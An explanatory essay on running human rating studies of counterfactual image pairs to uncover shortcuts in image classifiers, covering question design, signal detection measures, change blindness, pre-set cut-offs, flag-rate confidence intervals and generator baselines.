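The right number of raters depends on how long a judgement takes and who can make it. *CounterCount* (2026), which tests how well AI models count things in altered pictures, had 25 people answer for each image, gave them at most 25 seconds and took the majority answer. Almost anyone can do this task, since it only requires counting things such as legs. DeGrave and colleagues used two dermatologists with six years' experience each, who needed about half an hour for twenty pairs. At that speed, one person needs 24 hours to judge 960 pairs, which explains why the study used so few raters.

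If only one person rates the pairs, nobody can separate what is in the pictures from that person's taste. *DifFRACT* nevertheless uses a single rater in five of its ten blind evaluations. A second rater reveals disagreement, and a third can break a tie. Beyond that, adding pairs is usually more useful than adding raters, because even twenty-five people rating the same ten pairs give a firm result only for those ten.

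Expertise helps when the feature has a technical name. A layperson would not recognise an "atypical pigment network", one of the patterns dermatologists look for in a mole. But DeGrave warns that a specialist in dermoscopy may concentrate on the textbook patterns. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* reports a clear difference between how ophthalmologists and AI researchers responded to generated images of the retina (odds ratio 0.44, where 1 would mean no difference). Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe another solution from Google, in which experts from several disciplines interpret the generated changes together. This should widen the range of explanations they consider, but people who talk before they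 answer no longer give independent judgements.

Any attentive adult can rate image pairs for a feature like clouds over a palace, but someone from outside the project is better than someone inside it. DeGrave and colleagues fall short on this point, because their blinded raters evidently had a stake in the study. Their paper credits two of its authors, Cai and Roxana Daneshjou, with analysing the images.

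### Three questions to ask about a pair

The simplest question is whether the injected feature changed in the expected direction. Raters can answer "Is the sky cloudier in the second picture?" in a few seconds, and their yes-or-no answer can be recorded directly as a flag. But they can infer from the question where to look and which answer the tester hopes for. The question is also useless when nobody knows what the fault is. Asking "Which picture has the cloudier sky, or is there no noticeable difference?" is better because it at least doesn't suggest a direction. To measure how much the wording matters, a tester could copy a design from *CounterCount*, which recruited two groups of raters in the same way. Only one group received an extra instruction, with a warning that some images had been altered and a request to count only what they saw.

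DeGrave and colleagues asked dermatologists the open-ended question "What differs between these two pictures?" because they wanted to discover what the classifiers relied on, including features that no dermatologist would have listed. In the first stage, each dermatologist described the differences in 100 pairs in their own words and gave a direction for each difference. The researchers and the dermatologists then grouped similar descriptions into presets. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" both went under the prominence of skin grooves. In the second stage, the dermatologists chose from the presets, which was faster, but they could still type in something new.

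The dermatologists noted 45 attributes in the dermoscopic pairs alone, from "salt and pepper sign" to blurriness. Grouping observations into attributes takes judgement, and DeGrave concedes that other experts might have drawn finer or coarser distinctions. The final list for the clinical photographs still has separate entries for "color of pigmentation - darker" and "color of pigmentation darker" in the background skin. The grouping affects how often a change is counted. Suppose raters write "more clouds" for 20 pairs out of 100, "greyer sky" for 15 others and "gloomier weather" for another 10. A tester who merges the three will report that the sky changed in 45% of pairs, while one who keeps them separate will report no change more common than "more clouds", at 20%.

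Free descriptions also undercount changes, because raters don't mention everything they see. A rater who mentions only a new tower has not said whether the sky changed. The share of pairs in which raters mention a feature unprompted will therefore tend to be lower than the share in which they would confirm it if asked, so the two shares are not interchangeable.

A third question, "Is this still a palace?", is about the class rather than the feature. The answers separate the classifier's mistakes from cases where the building changed and the new label is right.

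*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to repair classifiers as well as to inspect them, with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A teacher, who may be a person, compares an original with its altered version and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. If it has, the pair is a "true counterfactual". Otherwise it is a "false counterfactual", and the altered picture is added to the training set under its original label. The classifier is then retrained, and the cycle repeats. For example, a classifier meant to recognise blond hair may have learned to go by gender because the training set contained few blond men. A search for a "not blond" version of a blond woman may then produce a blond man. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so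 the picture is added as "blond", and retraining on it discourages the classifier from relying on gender.

They track progress with what they call feedback accuracy,

number of altered pictures the teacher accepts ÷ number of altered pictures judged.

Here a high value is good because it means the classifier changes its answer when the class really changes. This score should not be confused with the flag rate for an irrelevant feature, where a high value is a bad sign about the classifier.

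The method works well in their tests, which used four sets of 1,000 pictures with a strong misleading correlation and a fifth set of microscope images. They averaged accuracy over every combination of class and misleading feature. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on simple drawings of squares, from 51.3% to 79.6% on faces with a misleading copyright tag, and from 55.3% to 78.7% on tissue samples, where a rival method reached 81.3%. Delzer and Bender, who also worked on this method, found it the most consistently effective in a broader comparison of such methods.

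Most of these results provide little evidence about human raters, because the teacher was usually a second neural network trained on data without the misleading correlation. But Bender and colleagues compared different teachers on the squares. A person and an automatic check of which part of the picture had changed both improved the classifier, though the second network improved it most. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier performed at chance, so the gain came from the content of the answers, not the additional pictures.

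"Is this still the same class?" can be the hardest of the three questions. The fifth set contains microscope images of follicles in rat ovaries. The number of cell layers around the egg defines a follicle's class, but size correlates with it, and the classifier had learned to use size. Anyone can see that a follicle has grown, but it takes training to tell whether its class has changed. For castles and palaces, there may be no firm answer. The question also doesn't show which feature changed, since "still a palace" fits a change in the lawn as well as a change in the sky. It is most useful alongside the question about the sky. If the clouds thickened and the building is plainly still a palace, the pair is much better evidence of a fault than if the building also grew battlements.

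### What the dermatologists found

DeGrave and colleagues turned the answers into a score for each attribute and direction:

score = number of times a rater noted the attribute in that direction ÷ (number of pairs × number of raters).

Suppose two dermatologists each review the same 100 pairs. One notes pinker skin in the malignant version 40 times and the other 24 times, so the score is 64/200, or 32%. They note pinker skin in the benign version 12 and 8 times, which gives 10%. The researchers called a direction predominant only if its score was more than twice that of the opposite direction. Here 32% is more than twice 10%, so pinkness counts as a sign of malignancy for that classifier. If the opposite score had been 18%, they would have recorded no predominant direction.

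The factor of two is meant to keep small differences from looking important. It is easy to apply but ignores the number of observations. Three mentions against one satisfy the rule, though the difference could easily be chance, while 60 against 31 fail it, though that difference is almost certainly not chance. Averaging also hides differences between the raters, since 50% may mean that both noted the attribute in half of the pairs or that one always did and the other never did. DeGrave reports that the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. He concludes that fine comparisons between the frequencies are probably not meaningful.

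For every classifier and both types of photograph, the most common difference between the two versions was how dark the mark on the skin was. It differed in the majority of pairs, and the malignant version was almost always darker. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data; there, the benign version tended to be darker. Dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. More colours within the mark also typically pointed towards malignancy. Three of the classifiers (DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection) responded to atypical pigment networks in dermoscopic images, and SIIM-ISIC in particular responded to a blue-white veil, another recognised sign of melanoma.

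The surrounding skin should matter less, but it often changed too. The dermatologists noted a pinker background in up to 42% of dermoscopic pairs (for SIIM-ISIC). Pinker skin went with "benign" for DeepDerm and with "malignant" for Scanoma. The researchers confirmed both directions in a separate test by changing only the colour of the photographs. In *More than skin deep*, a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave suggests that the pinkness could come from lighting or colour balance. Darker background skin was the second most frequent difference in the clinical pairs and consistently went with "malignant". It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The paper shows the frequencies of the remaining attributes only as squares of different sizes, without percentages.

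Hair usually counted towards "benign" in dermoscopic images, but sometimes towards "malignant" in clinical ones. Daneshjou, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. This would explain the clinical result, but the dermoscopic result would require many benign lesions on hairy skin instead. It is easy to think of an explanation for a surprising feature, but the explanation should at least match the direction the raters recorded.

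Nobody had planted a fault in the classifiers, so the study cannot show how many features they relied on that the dermatologists missed. Unlike the work by Dunn and colleagues, it did put several classifiers through the same procedure. If the generators simply tended to make malignant pictures pinker, they should have done so for both Scanoma and DeepDerm. The opposite results are hard to explain unless the classifiers themselves differ.

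### How visible the generator makes a change

Before anyone rated a pair, DeGrave and colleagues had adjusted how visible the changes would be. They trained each generator to reduce a loss with three parts,

L = L_real + λ·L_similar + L_answer.

L_real is high when the picture looks artificial, and L_answer is high when the classifier's score misses its target. L_similar is high when the generator cannot recover the reference image from the altered one, or cannot reproduce it when no change is needed. The weight λ thus sets the penalty for straying from the reference image. The technique's inventors had suggested a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it step by step, inspecting the pictures each time, until the differences became perceptible, and settled on 3.

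This was reasonable, since dermatologists cannot describe a change they cannot see. But the 42% for pinker skin depends on both the classifier and the setting, and the same classifier might have given a much lower figure with a weight of 30. Comparisons between the five classifiers are safer because all the generators used the same weight.

The choice of generation method matters as much as the setting. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows the results of several methods on sixteen randomly chosen pictures of faces, including the failures, and marks whether each attempt changed the classifier's answer. DiME and ACE change most answers, but through faint, low-contrast alterations. FastDiME rarely changes the answer. SCE changes it reliably, but often by adding masks or textures that no longer look like part of a face. Raters would see little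 in the pairs from DiME and ACE, and a screener would throw out many of those from SCE, so the same classifier could get very different flag rates depending on the method.

A tester should therefore choose the generator and its settings using a separate batch of trial pairs, write them down before rating starts, and keep them the same for the control classifier. A tester who adjusts them after seeing the flags is in effect choosing the flag rate.

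### A rating sheet for the castle and palace fault

The sheet below is for pairs of an original and its altered version, which the tester has screened one picture at a time. Pairs from the faulty classifier and the control are shuffled together, with the original on a random side. Raters work alone. For the first twenty pairs, they answer only questions 1 and 2, before seeing the other questions, because the list in question 3 reveals what the tester might be interested in. They then answer questions 1, 3 and 4 for the remaining pairs. Three of the features in question 3 are decoys, which make the planted one harder to guess. The brightness decoy also helps distinguish a cloudier sky from a picture that is darker all over.

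| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Can you judge both pictures? | Yes / No, because: ____ (if no, go to the next pair) |
| 2. What differs between A and B? | In your own words, with the picture that has more of it: ____ |
| 3a. Which picture has the cloudier sky? | A / B / No noticeable difference / Sky not visible in both |
| 3b. Which picture has more trees and grass? | A / B / No noticeable difference |
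| 3c. Which picture shows the building from closer up? | A / B / No noticeable difference |
| 3d. Which picture is brighter overall? | A / B / No noticeable difference |
| 4a. What is the building in picture A? | Castle / Palace / Could be either / Neither |
| 4b. What is the building in picture B? | Castle / Palace / Could be either / Neither |

The tester keeps a key, hidden from the raters, that records for each pair the classifier, which picture is the original, and which picture the classifier labelled "castle". A pair counts as flagged if the answer to 3a is the picture labelled "castle", whichever picture is the original. "No noticeable difference" and the picture labelled "palace" both count as unflagged, but the tester records them separately, because if raters often choose the "palace" picture, that suggests the generator is changing the sky for reasons unrelated to the classifier.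 The tester excludes pairs with "No" in question 1 or "Sky not visible in both" in 3a, and lists them with the reason.

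## Deciding when a change is noticeable

Dunn and colleagues counted a pair when the injected feature had "noticeably" changed, which can mean three things. A change can be physically present, so that a measurement would find more cloud in one picture than in the other. It can be detectable, so that someone comparing the two skies can tell which is cloudier. Or it can be large enough that the rater thinks it matters. The International Telecommunication Union separates detection from importance in its *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). Viewers grade a damaged picture on a five-step scale that has separate grades for "imperceptible" and "perceptible, but not annoying".

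Suppose clouds cover 20% of the sky over a palace before the search begins. If they cover 22% afterwards, few people would see the change. If they cover 30%, most people could probably pick out the cloudier sky when asked, but some would think the difference too small to flag. At 70%, hardly anyone would hesitate to flag it. Raters can also miss a change that is big enough to matter. Someone concentrating on the towers may miss a rise to 50%, then call it obvious once it is pointed out.

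Flagging every change that is physically present is a poor rule. The generator redraws the whole picture, so the amount of cloud will almost never be exactly the same in both images, and it might increase in about half of the pairs even if the classifier ignores the sky. The tester should choose between flagging changes that raters can detect and flagging changes above a certain size. If the raters are left to choose, the results will mix the two rules.

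### Seeing a change and reporting it

Two raters can see equally well and still report very different flag rates. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how readily that person says yes. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that every sensation contains some random error. If someone repeatedly compares weights of 20 and 18 grams, the lighter one will occasionally feel heavier. On this view, a person who then calls the lighter weight heavier is reporting what they felt, not guessing.

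Comparing two skies works in the same way. For each pair, the rater forms an impression of how much the sky has clouded over. Pairs with a real change give stronger impressions on average, but sometimes an unchanged sky looks cloudier, perhaps because the building below it became darker. The theory assumes that impressions from changed and unchanged pairs follow separate but overlapping bell curves. The rater flags a pair when the impression is stronger than some level, called the criterion. A lower criterion catches more real changes but also produces more false alarms, so no single criterion is correct.

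Nobody can observe the curves directly, but a tester can work out how far apart they are from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of changed pairs that the rater flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of unchanged pairs that the rater flags. The rater's sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. A point 0.74 standard deviations above the middle has 77% of the curve below it, so z(0.77) is 0.74. The Excel function NORM.S.INV does the conversion. A rater who flags changed and unchanged pairs equally often has a d′ of 0.

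Take two raters, one balanced and one cautious:

| | Balanced rater | Cautious rater |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| z(H) | 0.74 | 0 |
| z(F) | −0.74 | −1.48 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.5 | about 1.5 |
| Flag rate if half the pairs contain a real change | 50% | 28% |

The flag rate in the last row is the average of H and F, because half of the pairs are of each kind. The two raters see equally well, but the balanced rater flags 50% of the pairs and the cautious rater only 28%, because the cautious rater wants more evidence before flagging one. Someone who saw only these rates might conclude that the cautious rater has worse eyesight, or that the two raters had judged different classifiers. Counting correct answers is also misleading, because the balanced rater judges about 77% of the pairs correctly and the cautious rater about 72%.

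A second formula gives the position of the criterion:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The value of c is 0 for the balanced rater, 0.74 for the cautious one, and negative for someone who flags too readily. The sign is easy to get backwards. In Wixted's article, the text gives people who say yes too readily a negative c, but a table gives them positive values.

To calculate H and F, the tester needs some pairs in which the sky is known to have changed and some in which it is known to be the same. Wixted describes a memory test in which people see 25 faces and later say whether they recognise them. If the test contains only those 25 faces, a person with no memory at all can get a perfect score by saying yes every time. Wixted calls this a surprisingly common mistake. A castle-and-palace test with only changed skies would have the same flaw, since a rater could score 100% by flagging every pair.

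The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because its z is infinite. Wixted replaces a false-alarm rate of 0 with 0.5/N, where N is the number of unchanged pairs, and a hit rate of 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of changed pairs. A rater who flags none of 40 unchanged pairs then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.0125. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for the most common kinds of task.

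### What shifts the criterion

People asked whether they noticed something tend to answer cautiously. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) measured this in five experiments with more than 25,000 people, reported in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. In one experiment, participants judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared beside it without warning. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had reported noticing nothing, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

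In another of the experiments, three quarters of the participants were shown an unexpected shape that crossed the screen for several seconds, and the rest were shown no unexpected shape. The hit rate was 0.71 and the false-alarm rate 0.073, which gives a d′ of 2.0 and a clearly cautious c of 0.45. These figures hardly depend on the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. If one were 25% wider or narrower than the other, c would be 0.44 and d′ would stay between 1.9 and 2.1.

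Raters may be less cautious than Nartker and colleagues' participants, because raters know they are looking for differences, while the participants were busy with another task. But some of the reasons for caution that Nartker and colleagues suggest also apply to raters. They may doubt whether what they saw counts as unusual, or say no to avoid having to describe it.

Knowing what to look for has the opposite effect. *Mistaking imagination for reality* reports that people become more willing to say they see a stimulus when they are imagining it. A rater who has read the question "Is the sky cloudier?" will probably picture clouds, and may then flag more skies, both changed and unchanged. The wording of the instructions also matters. "Flag the pair if you are sure the sky is cloudier" sets a stricter criterion than "flag the pair if the sky looks cloudier", and should give a lower flag rate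 for the same pairs.

### Forced choice, thresholds and scales

A tester can remove the criterion from the task by using a forced choice, in which the rater has to say which of the two pictures has the cloudier sky, even if the skies look the same. Wixted considers even the percentage of correct answers a fair measure here, because the rater simply picks the picture that gives the stronger impression. *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices* (2018) points out that raters also don't have to agree on what the words or numbers on a scale mean. For example, two people who disagree about what counts as "noticeably" cloudier can still agree on which sky is cloudier.

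In a forced-choice test, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and about half of the guesses will be in the expected direction. If the sky had changed in none of 200 pairs, about 100 pairs would still count as flagged. A forced-choice rate therefore has to be compared with 50%, while the baseline for yes-or-no answers could in principle be zero.

Forced choice also detects effects too small to matter. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs to push neural networks towards a label such as "cat", changing each pixel's colour values by at most 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people looked at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They agreed with the networks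 about three to seven percentage points more often than chance. A casual viewer would dismiss such changes as noise, and an effect this small is almost no evidence about any single pair.

Some raters who are forced to choose will guess from the wrong feature. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* examined images made to fool neural networks and found that people agreed only weakly with the networks. This agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour and on the few answers available. Similarly, a rater who has to choose the cloudier of two equally cloudy skies may pick the picture that is darker overall. If the search tends to darken pictures as it moves them towards "castle", those guesses will look like evidence about clouds.

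A "tie" option spares raters from guessing when they can't see a difference. *Perceptual quality comparison between single-layer and scalable videos* (2012) used the task both with and without this option. When the option is available, though, each rater has to decide how similar two skies must be to count as the same, so the answers again depend on the rater's criterion. "No noticeable difference" on the castle-and-palace rating sheet is a tie option of this kind, and a tester who wants to measure detection alone should leave it out.

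Forced choices can also be used to find the smallest change people can see, which psychologists call a just-noticeable difference. For example, a tester could paste known amounts of cloud into a palace's sky, making the difference smaller after correct answers and larger after mistakes until it settles around a threshold. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes similar laboratory searches and online versions in which people move a slider. The resulting threshold is in physical units, such as an extra 8% of the sky, and depends much less on what any one person means by "noticeable".

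Whether a change counts as noticeable depends on a convention about how often people must see it. A common threshold is the point at which people detect the change half of the time. The 2012 video study used 75% correct answers in a forced choice, which is likewise halfway between guessing and certainty. Halfway is a sensible choice, but nothing about human vision requires it. In *The First Comprehensive Dataset with Multiple Distortion Types for Visual Just-Noticeable Differences* (2023), online workers watched an original and an altered image alternate eight times a second and answered "no flicker", "slight flicker" or "obvious flicker". Surprisingly, the researchers counted images rated "slight flicker" as below the threshold, even though that answer meant the workers could see small changes.

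Graded scales let raters say how large a change looks, so the tester can choose one cut-off instead of each rater using their own. ITU's scale has five steps. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) uses a continuous scale from 0 to 100, without intermediate labels because they can influence the answer. Raters can still differ over what "slightly cloudier" means or what deserves a 40. ITU also warns that most such grades depend on the range of pictures a viewer has seen and shouldn't be read as absolute. For example, a moderate bank of cloud will seem slight to a rater who has just seen ten thunderstorms.

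### Large changes that people miss

So far the rater has compared the two skies. People often fail to make such comparisons and can overlook large changes in plain view, which psychologists call change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated an original photograph with a version in which one object had moved, changed colour or disappeared. A blank field lasting 80 milliseconds separated the pictures. Ten people in each experiment pressed a key when they saw the change and then described it.

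Before the experiment, five other people had briefly described each scene. When the change affected something that at least three of them had mentioned, observers needed an average of 7.3 alternations, or 4.7 seconds, to find it. When it affected something that none of them had mentioned, observers needed an average of 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, even though these changes covered a larger area on average. For some pictures, they needed more than 80 alternations. Without the blanks, people found either kind of change in about a second, because the sudden movement drew their eyes to it.

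Someone describing a picture of a castle might well not mention the sky, so raters could easily be slow to notice a change in the clouds. But when Rensink and colleagues named the changing part of the scene beforehand as a cue, people found changes much faster. If the cue was always right, it no longer made a significant difference whether the part was one that people tend to mention. A question about the sky gives raters this kind of cue, which they don't have when they describe the differences in their own words.

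How the pictures are shown on the screen also matters. *Spotting the difference between pairs of nearly identical Perlin images* (Poom and Fällmar, 2022) compared four arrangements, using cloudy grey patterns that resemble medical scans. One picture in each pair contained an extra lighter or darker blob about 2 centimetres across. Thirty people searched the same 30 pairs in every arrangement, with up to 30 seconds for each pair, and then clicked where they thought the blob was. The misses below include both wrong clicks and searches that ran out of time.

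| Arrangement | Missed in total | Nothing found in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 23% | 7% |
| One above the other | 43% | 6% |
| Alternating in one place, with a blank of 0.2 seconds | 19% | 2.4% |
| Alternating in one place, with no blank | 0.3% | 0% |

Total misses for side-by-side pictures did not differ significantly from total misses for alternation with a blank. The large improvements came from not stacking the pictures and from removing the blank. The arrangement without a blank always came last, so practice may have helped a little, but it can hardly explain a drop from 19% to 0.3%. Every pair contained a blob, so the experiment measured misses but could not measure false alarms. However, having to click on the right place made it difficult to claim to have seen a blob without seeing it.

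We shouldn't expect a miss rate as low as 0.3% in a castle-and-palace test. Poom and Fällmar's pictures were identical except for the blob, so only the blob flickered when they alternated. When a generator redraws a palace, the walls and lawn may change too, making a change in the sky harder to notice. Alternating the images will probably still help, especially when the question names the sky.

Flicker may also make small changes look larger than they are. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) cites earlier work by the same group in which a flicker test was about twice as sensitive as side-by-side forced choice, although the flicker test took place in a laboratory and the forced-choice test online. The 2025 study with the scale from 0 to 100 shows both images in the same place but avoids flicker, because flicker amplifies differences and could bias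 judgements of their size. A good compromise is to let the rater switch between the two pictures in one place with a button, as one of ITU's methods does. ITU's viewers typically switch two or three times and look at each picture for up to ten seconds. Whichever display the tester chooses, the control classifier's pairs need the same one.

### Fixing the cut-off in advance

A tester can give raters a shared idea of the scale with anchor images, which are examples of particular amounts of change. According to ITU, the tester can either show the most extreme examples at the start and identify them as extreme, or scatter them through the session without comment. For clouds, borderline examples would also help, such as a pair that only just counts as "slightly cloudier" and another that only just counts as "clearly cloudier". The anchors should come from pictures that are not part of the test.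 ITU also recommends starting the first session with about five practice pictures, whose grades the tester discards, and limiting each session to half an hour.

Pairs with known answers show how well raters detect a change and how cautious they are about reporting one. For the changed pairs, the tester can add or remove a known amount of cloud in a generated palace, using the same range of sizes that the search tends to produce. For the unchanged pairs, the tester can alter the lawn or the brightness of the building and leave the sky alone. Two identical copies would be too easy, because they contain no difference that a rater could mistake for a change in the clouds. If the changes in the known pairs are much easier to see than those in the real pairs, the hit rate will overstate how well raters do on the real pairs.

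The tester mixes these pairs in with the others, unmarked, and calculates H and F for each rater. With 40 changed pairs, a hit rate of 0.77 is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, so small differences between raters could easily be due to chance. H and F can later help correct the flag rate for raters' errors.

Raters can then grade each pair, for example as "no cloudier", "barely cloudier", "slightly cloudier", "clearly cloudier" or "much cloudier", with matching grades for skies that have cleared. ITU advises testers to decide what counts as acceptable before an assessment begins. They should also decide in advance which grade counts as a flag. The table below shows how much this choice affects the results for an imaginary rater with a d′ of 1.5, when half the pairs contain a real change.

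| Lowest grade that counts as a flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely cloudier | 0.93 | 0.50 | 72% |
| Slightly cloudier | 0.77 | 0.23 | 50% |
| Clearly cloudier | 0.50 | 0.07 | 28% |
| Much cloudier | 0.23 | 0.01 | 12% |

The rater's eyesight and the pictures are the same in every row, so a tester who picked the cut-off after seeing the results could report a flag rate anywhere from 12% to 72%. Testers can prevent this by choosing one cut-off beforehand for the main result and publishing the flag rates at the others next to it. The choice of cut-off hardly matters if the faulty classifier's pairs get more flags than the control's at every cut-off, but a difference that appears at only one is suspect.

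For the known pairs, plotting H against F at each cut-off in the grades gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve measures how well the rater separates changed from unchanged skies. Wixted notes that this measure does not require the two distributions to be equally wide or bell-shaped.

### Measuring the clouds instead

One objection is that a program could measure the clouds instead. It could estimate the percentage of the sky they cover and flag every pair in which coverage changes by at least 10 percentage points in the expected direction. It would give the same answer every time, whereas people can get tired or guess what the tester hopes to find.

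But someone has to choose 10 points over 5 or 20, and decide whether haze counts as cloud and whether thin white cloud counts as much as a thunderhead. An overcast sky that turns from pale grey to nearly black has 100% cloud cover both before and after, so the program would record no change where any rater would see one. Basing the cut-off on a just-noticeable difference would tie it to human vision, but the tester would still have to choose how often people must see the change. Using a program therefore moves the arbitrary choice from the rater to the program's settings without removing it.

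Measuring the change with a program is still an improvement in some ways. The settings are written down and apply equally to the faulty classifier and the control, and anyone who disagrees with a 10-point threshold can run the program again with 20. For cloud cover or colour strength, which are fairly easy to measure, it helps to report the measurement alongside the raters' grades and look closely at the pairs where the two disagree. A 10-point rise that every rater overlooks may still be a clue to what the classifier uses, but it would not have helped anyone find the fault by looking at the images.

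## Calculating the flag rate and comparing it with a control

The number of flagged pairs and the number of pairs judged, which determine the flag rate, both depend on how the tester handles attempts that never produced a usable answer.

Suppose a tester makes 120 attempts to turn a "palace" into a "castle" (all numbers here are invented). In 10 of them, the search stops before the label changes. A screener rejects 6 damaged pictures, and the rater can't judge 4 of the remaining 104 pairs because too little sky is visible. If the rater flags 60 of the 100 judged pairs, the flag rate is 60%.

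The tester leaves failed searches out of the denominator because they produce no pair to judge. The tester should still report flags per attempt, here 60 out of 120, or 50%, because the search may fail more often on one classifier than on another.

A rater who answers "cannot tell" may mean that the skies look equally cloudy, in which case the pair counts as unflagged, or that the sky isn't visible, in which case the pair is left out of the denominator. *Seroprevalence and risk factors of Brucella ovis in domestic sheep in Wyoming*, a survey of a sheep disease, instead counted animals with indeterminate blood tests as negative. That rule is acceptable if the tester states it, but with generated images it would lower the flag rate most for the classifier whose pairs have the worst-drawn skies.

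The flag rate could be anywhere from 58% (60 of 104), if none of the 4 unjudged pairs deserved a flag, to 62% (64 of 104), if all of them did. When that range is too wide to ignore, the tester can reweight the judged pairs to resemble the full set. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, did this for a survey in which 19 of 244 pregnant women declined an HIV test. They gave more weight to tested women who resembled those who declined, and the estimated share with HIV rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. If most of the unjudged pairs were night scenes, for example, a tester could give more weight to the judged night scenes.

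### One rate for each direction

The tester should calculate separate rates for pairs that start as palaces and pairs that start as castles, because an average can hide a large difference between the two, as it would have for the oranges and lemons.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) found an even larger gap in *xGEMs*, where they trained a classifier to tell black hair from blond using only black-haired men and blond women. They then altered faces until the hair label changed, and used a second network to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It had in 77% of the black-haired men and in under 1% of the black-haired women. The average for all black-haired faces was 40%, which is far from the rate for either group. The rates differ because altering a face to look more "blond" to this classifier also makes it look more like a woman's, which can change the apparent gender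 of a man but not of a woman.

### How precise a rate is

Another 100 pairs would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if the tester repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rate that an unlimited supply of pairs would give. For a share p of n pairs, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

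where z is 1.96 for 95%.

The sky above the palace became cloudy in 67% of Dunn and colleagues' pairs. With 100 pairs, the middle of the interval is 0.689 ÷ 1.038, or 0.664, and the half-width is 0.091, so the interval runs from about 57% to 75%. The rate for the ballpoint pens that became "screwdrivers" was 9%, which gives an interval from about 5% to 16%.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), is good enough when the flag rate is near 50% but misleading when it is near 0% or 100%. For a control classifier with no flags in 100 pairs, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that a flag could never occur. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

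Quadrupling the number of pairs makes the interval only about half as wide. With 400 pairs instead of 100, a rate of 9% would have an interval from about 7% to 12%. Both formulas account only for chance variation in which pairs the generator produced. They don't correct for rater error, so if a rater keeps seeing clouds that aren't there, the interval will be narrow but centered on the wrong rate.

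### Why zero is the wrong baseline

The interval for the pens excludes zero, but that alone is not good evidence of a fault, because a classifier without the fault can also produce flags. Generators reproduce the associations in their training photographs, such as castles with grey skies, whether or not the classifier uses the sky.

Generators do this even when no classifier is steering them. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes a chest X-ray generator that also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex when it was pushed harder to show a medical finding. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) compares four generators by using each to redraw X-rays as if the beam had passed through the chest in the opposite direction. An automatic checker still identified the patient's original sex in 93% to 95%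 of the images from three of the generators, but in only 73% of the images from the fourth. The checker's mistakes can't account for that gap, so the baseline must depend on the generator.

When a classifier is involved, it is harder to tell where a change came from. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows faces that an earlier method had changed from "young" to "old". Some of the women acquired dark patches on the chin, which the paper attributes to the link between beards and age among men. The classifier, the generator, or both could have learned that link. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* describes the same difficulty more generally, noting that a counterfactual may reflect what the generator learned about plausible images, or a quirk of the search, instead of the classifier's decision boundary.

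The generator's associations can also hide a fault. The method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) tends to leave the picture mostly unchanged when the requested combination is rare in its training photographs, such as a woman with a beard. A classifier could therefore rely heavily on the requested feature and still get a flag rate near zero.

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) provides the best published measurement of a baseline. The researchers trained one smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women didn't, and another on photographs in which smiling wasn't linked to gender. They used three generation methods to alter faces until the smile label changed, and a separate network checked whether the person's apparent gender had changed too.

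| Method and requested label | Gender changed, unbiased classifier | Gender changed, biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration, "smiling" | 7% | 12% |
| xGEM+, "smiling" | 13% | 29% |
| DiVE, "smiling" | 10% | 22% |
| Progressive Exaggeration, "not smiling" | 8% | 35% |
| xGEM+, "not smiling" | 15% | 33% |
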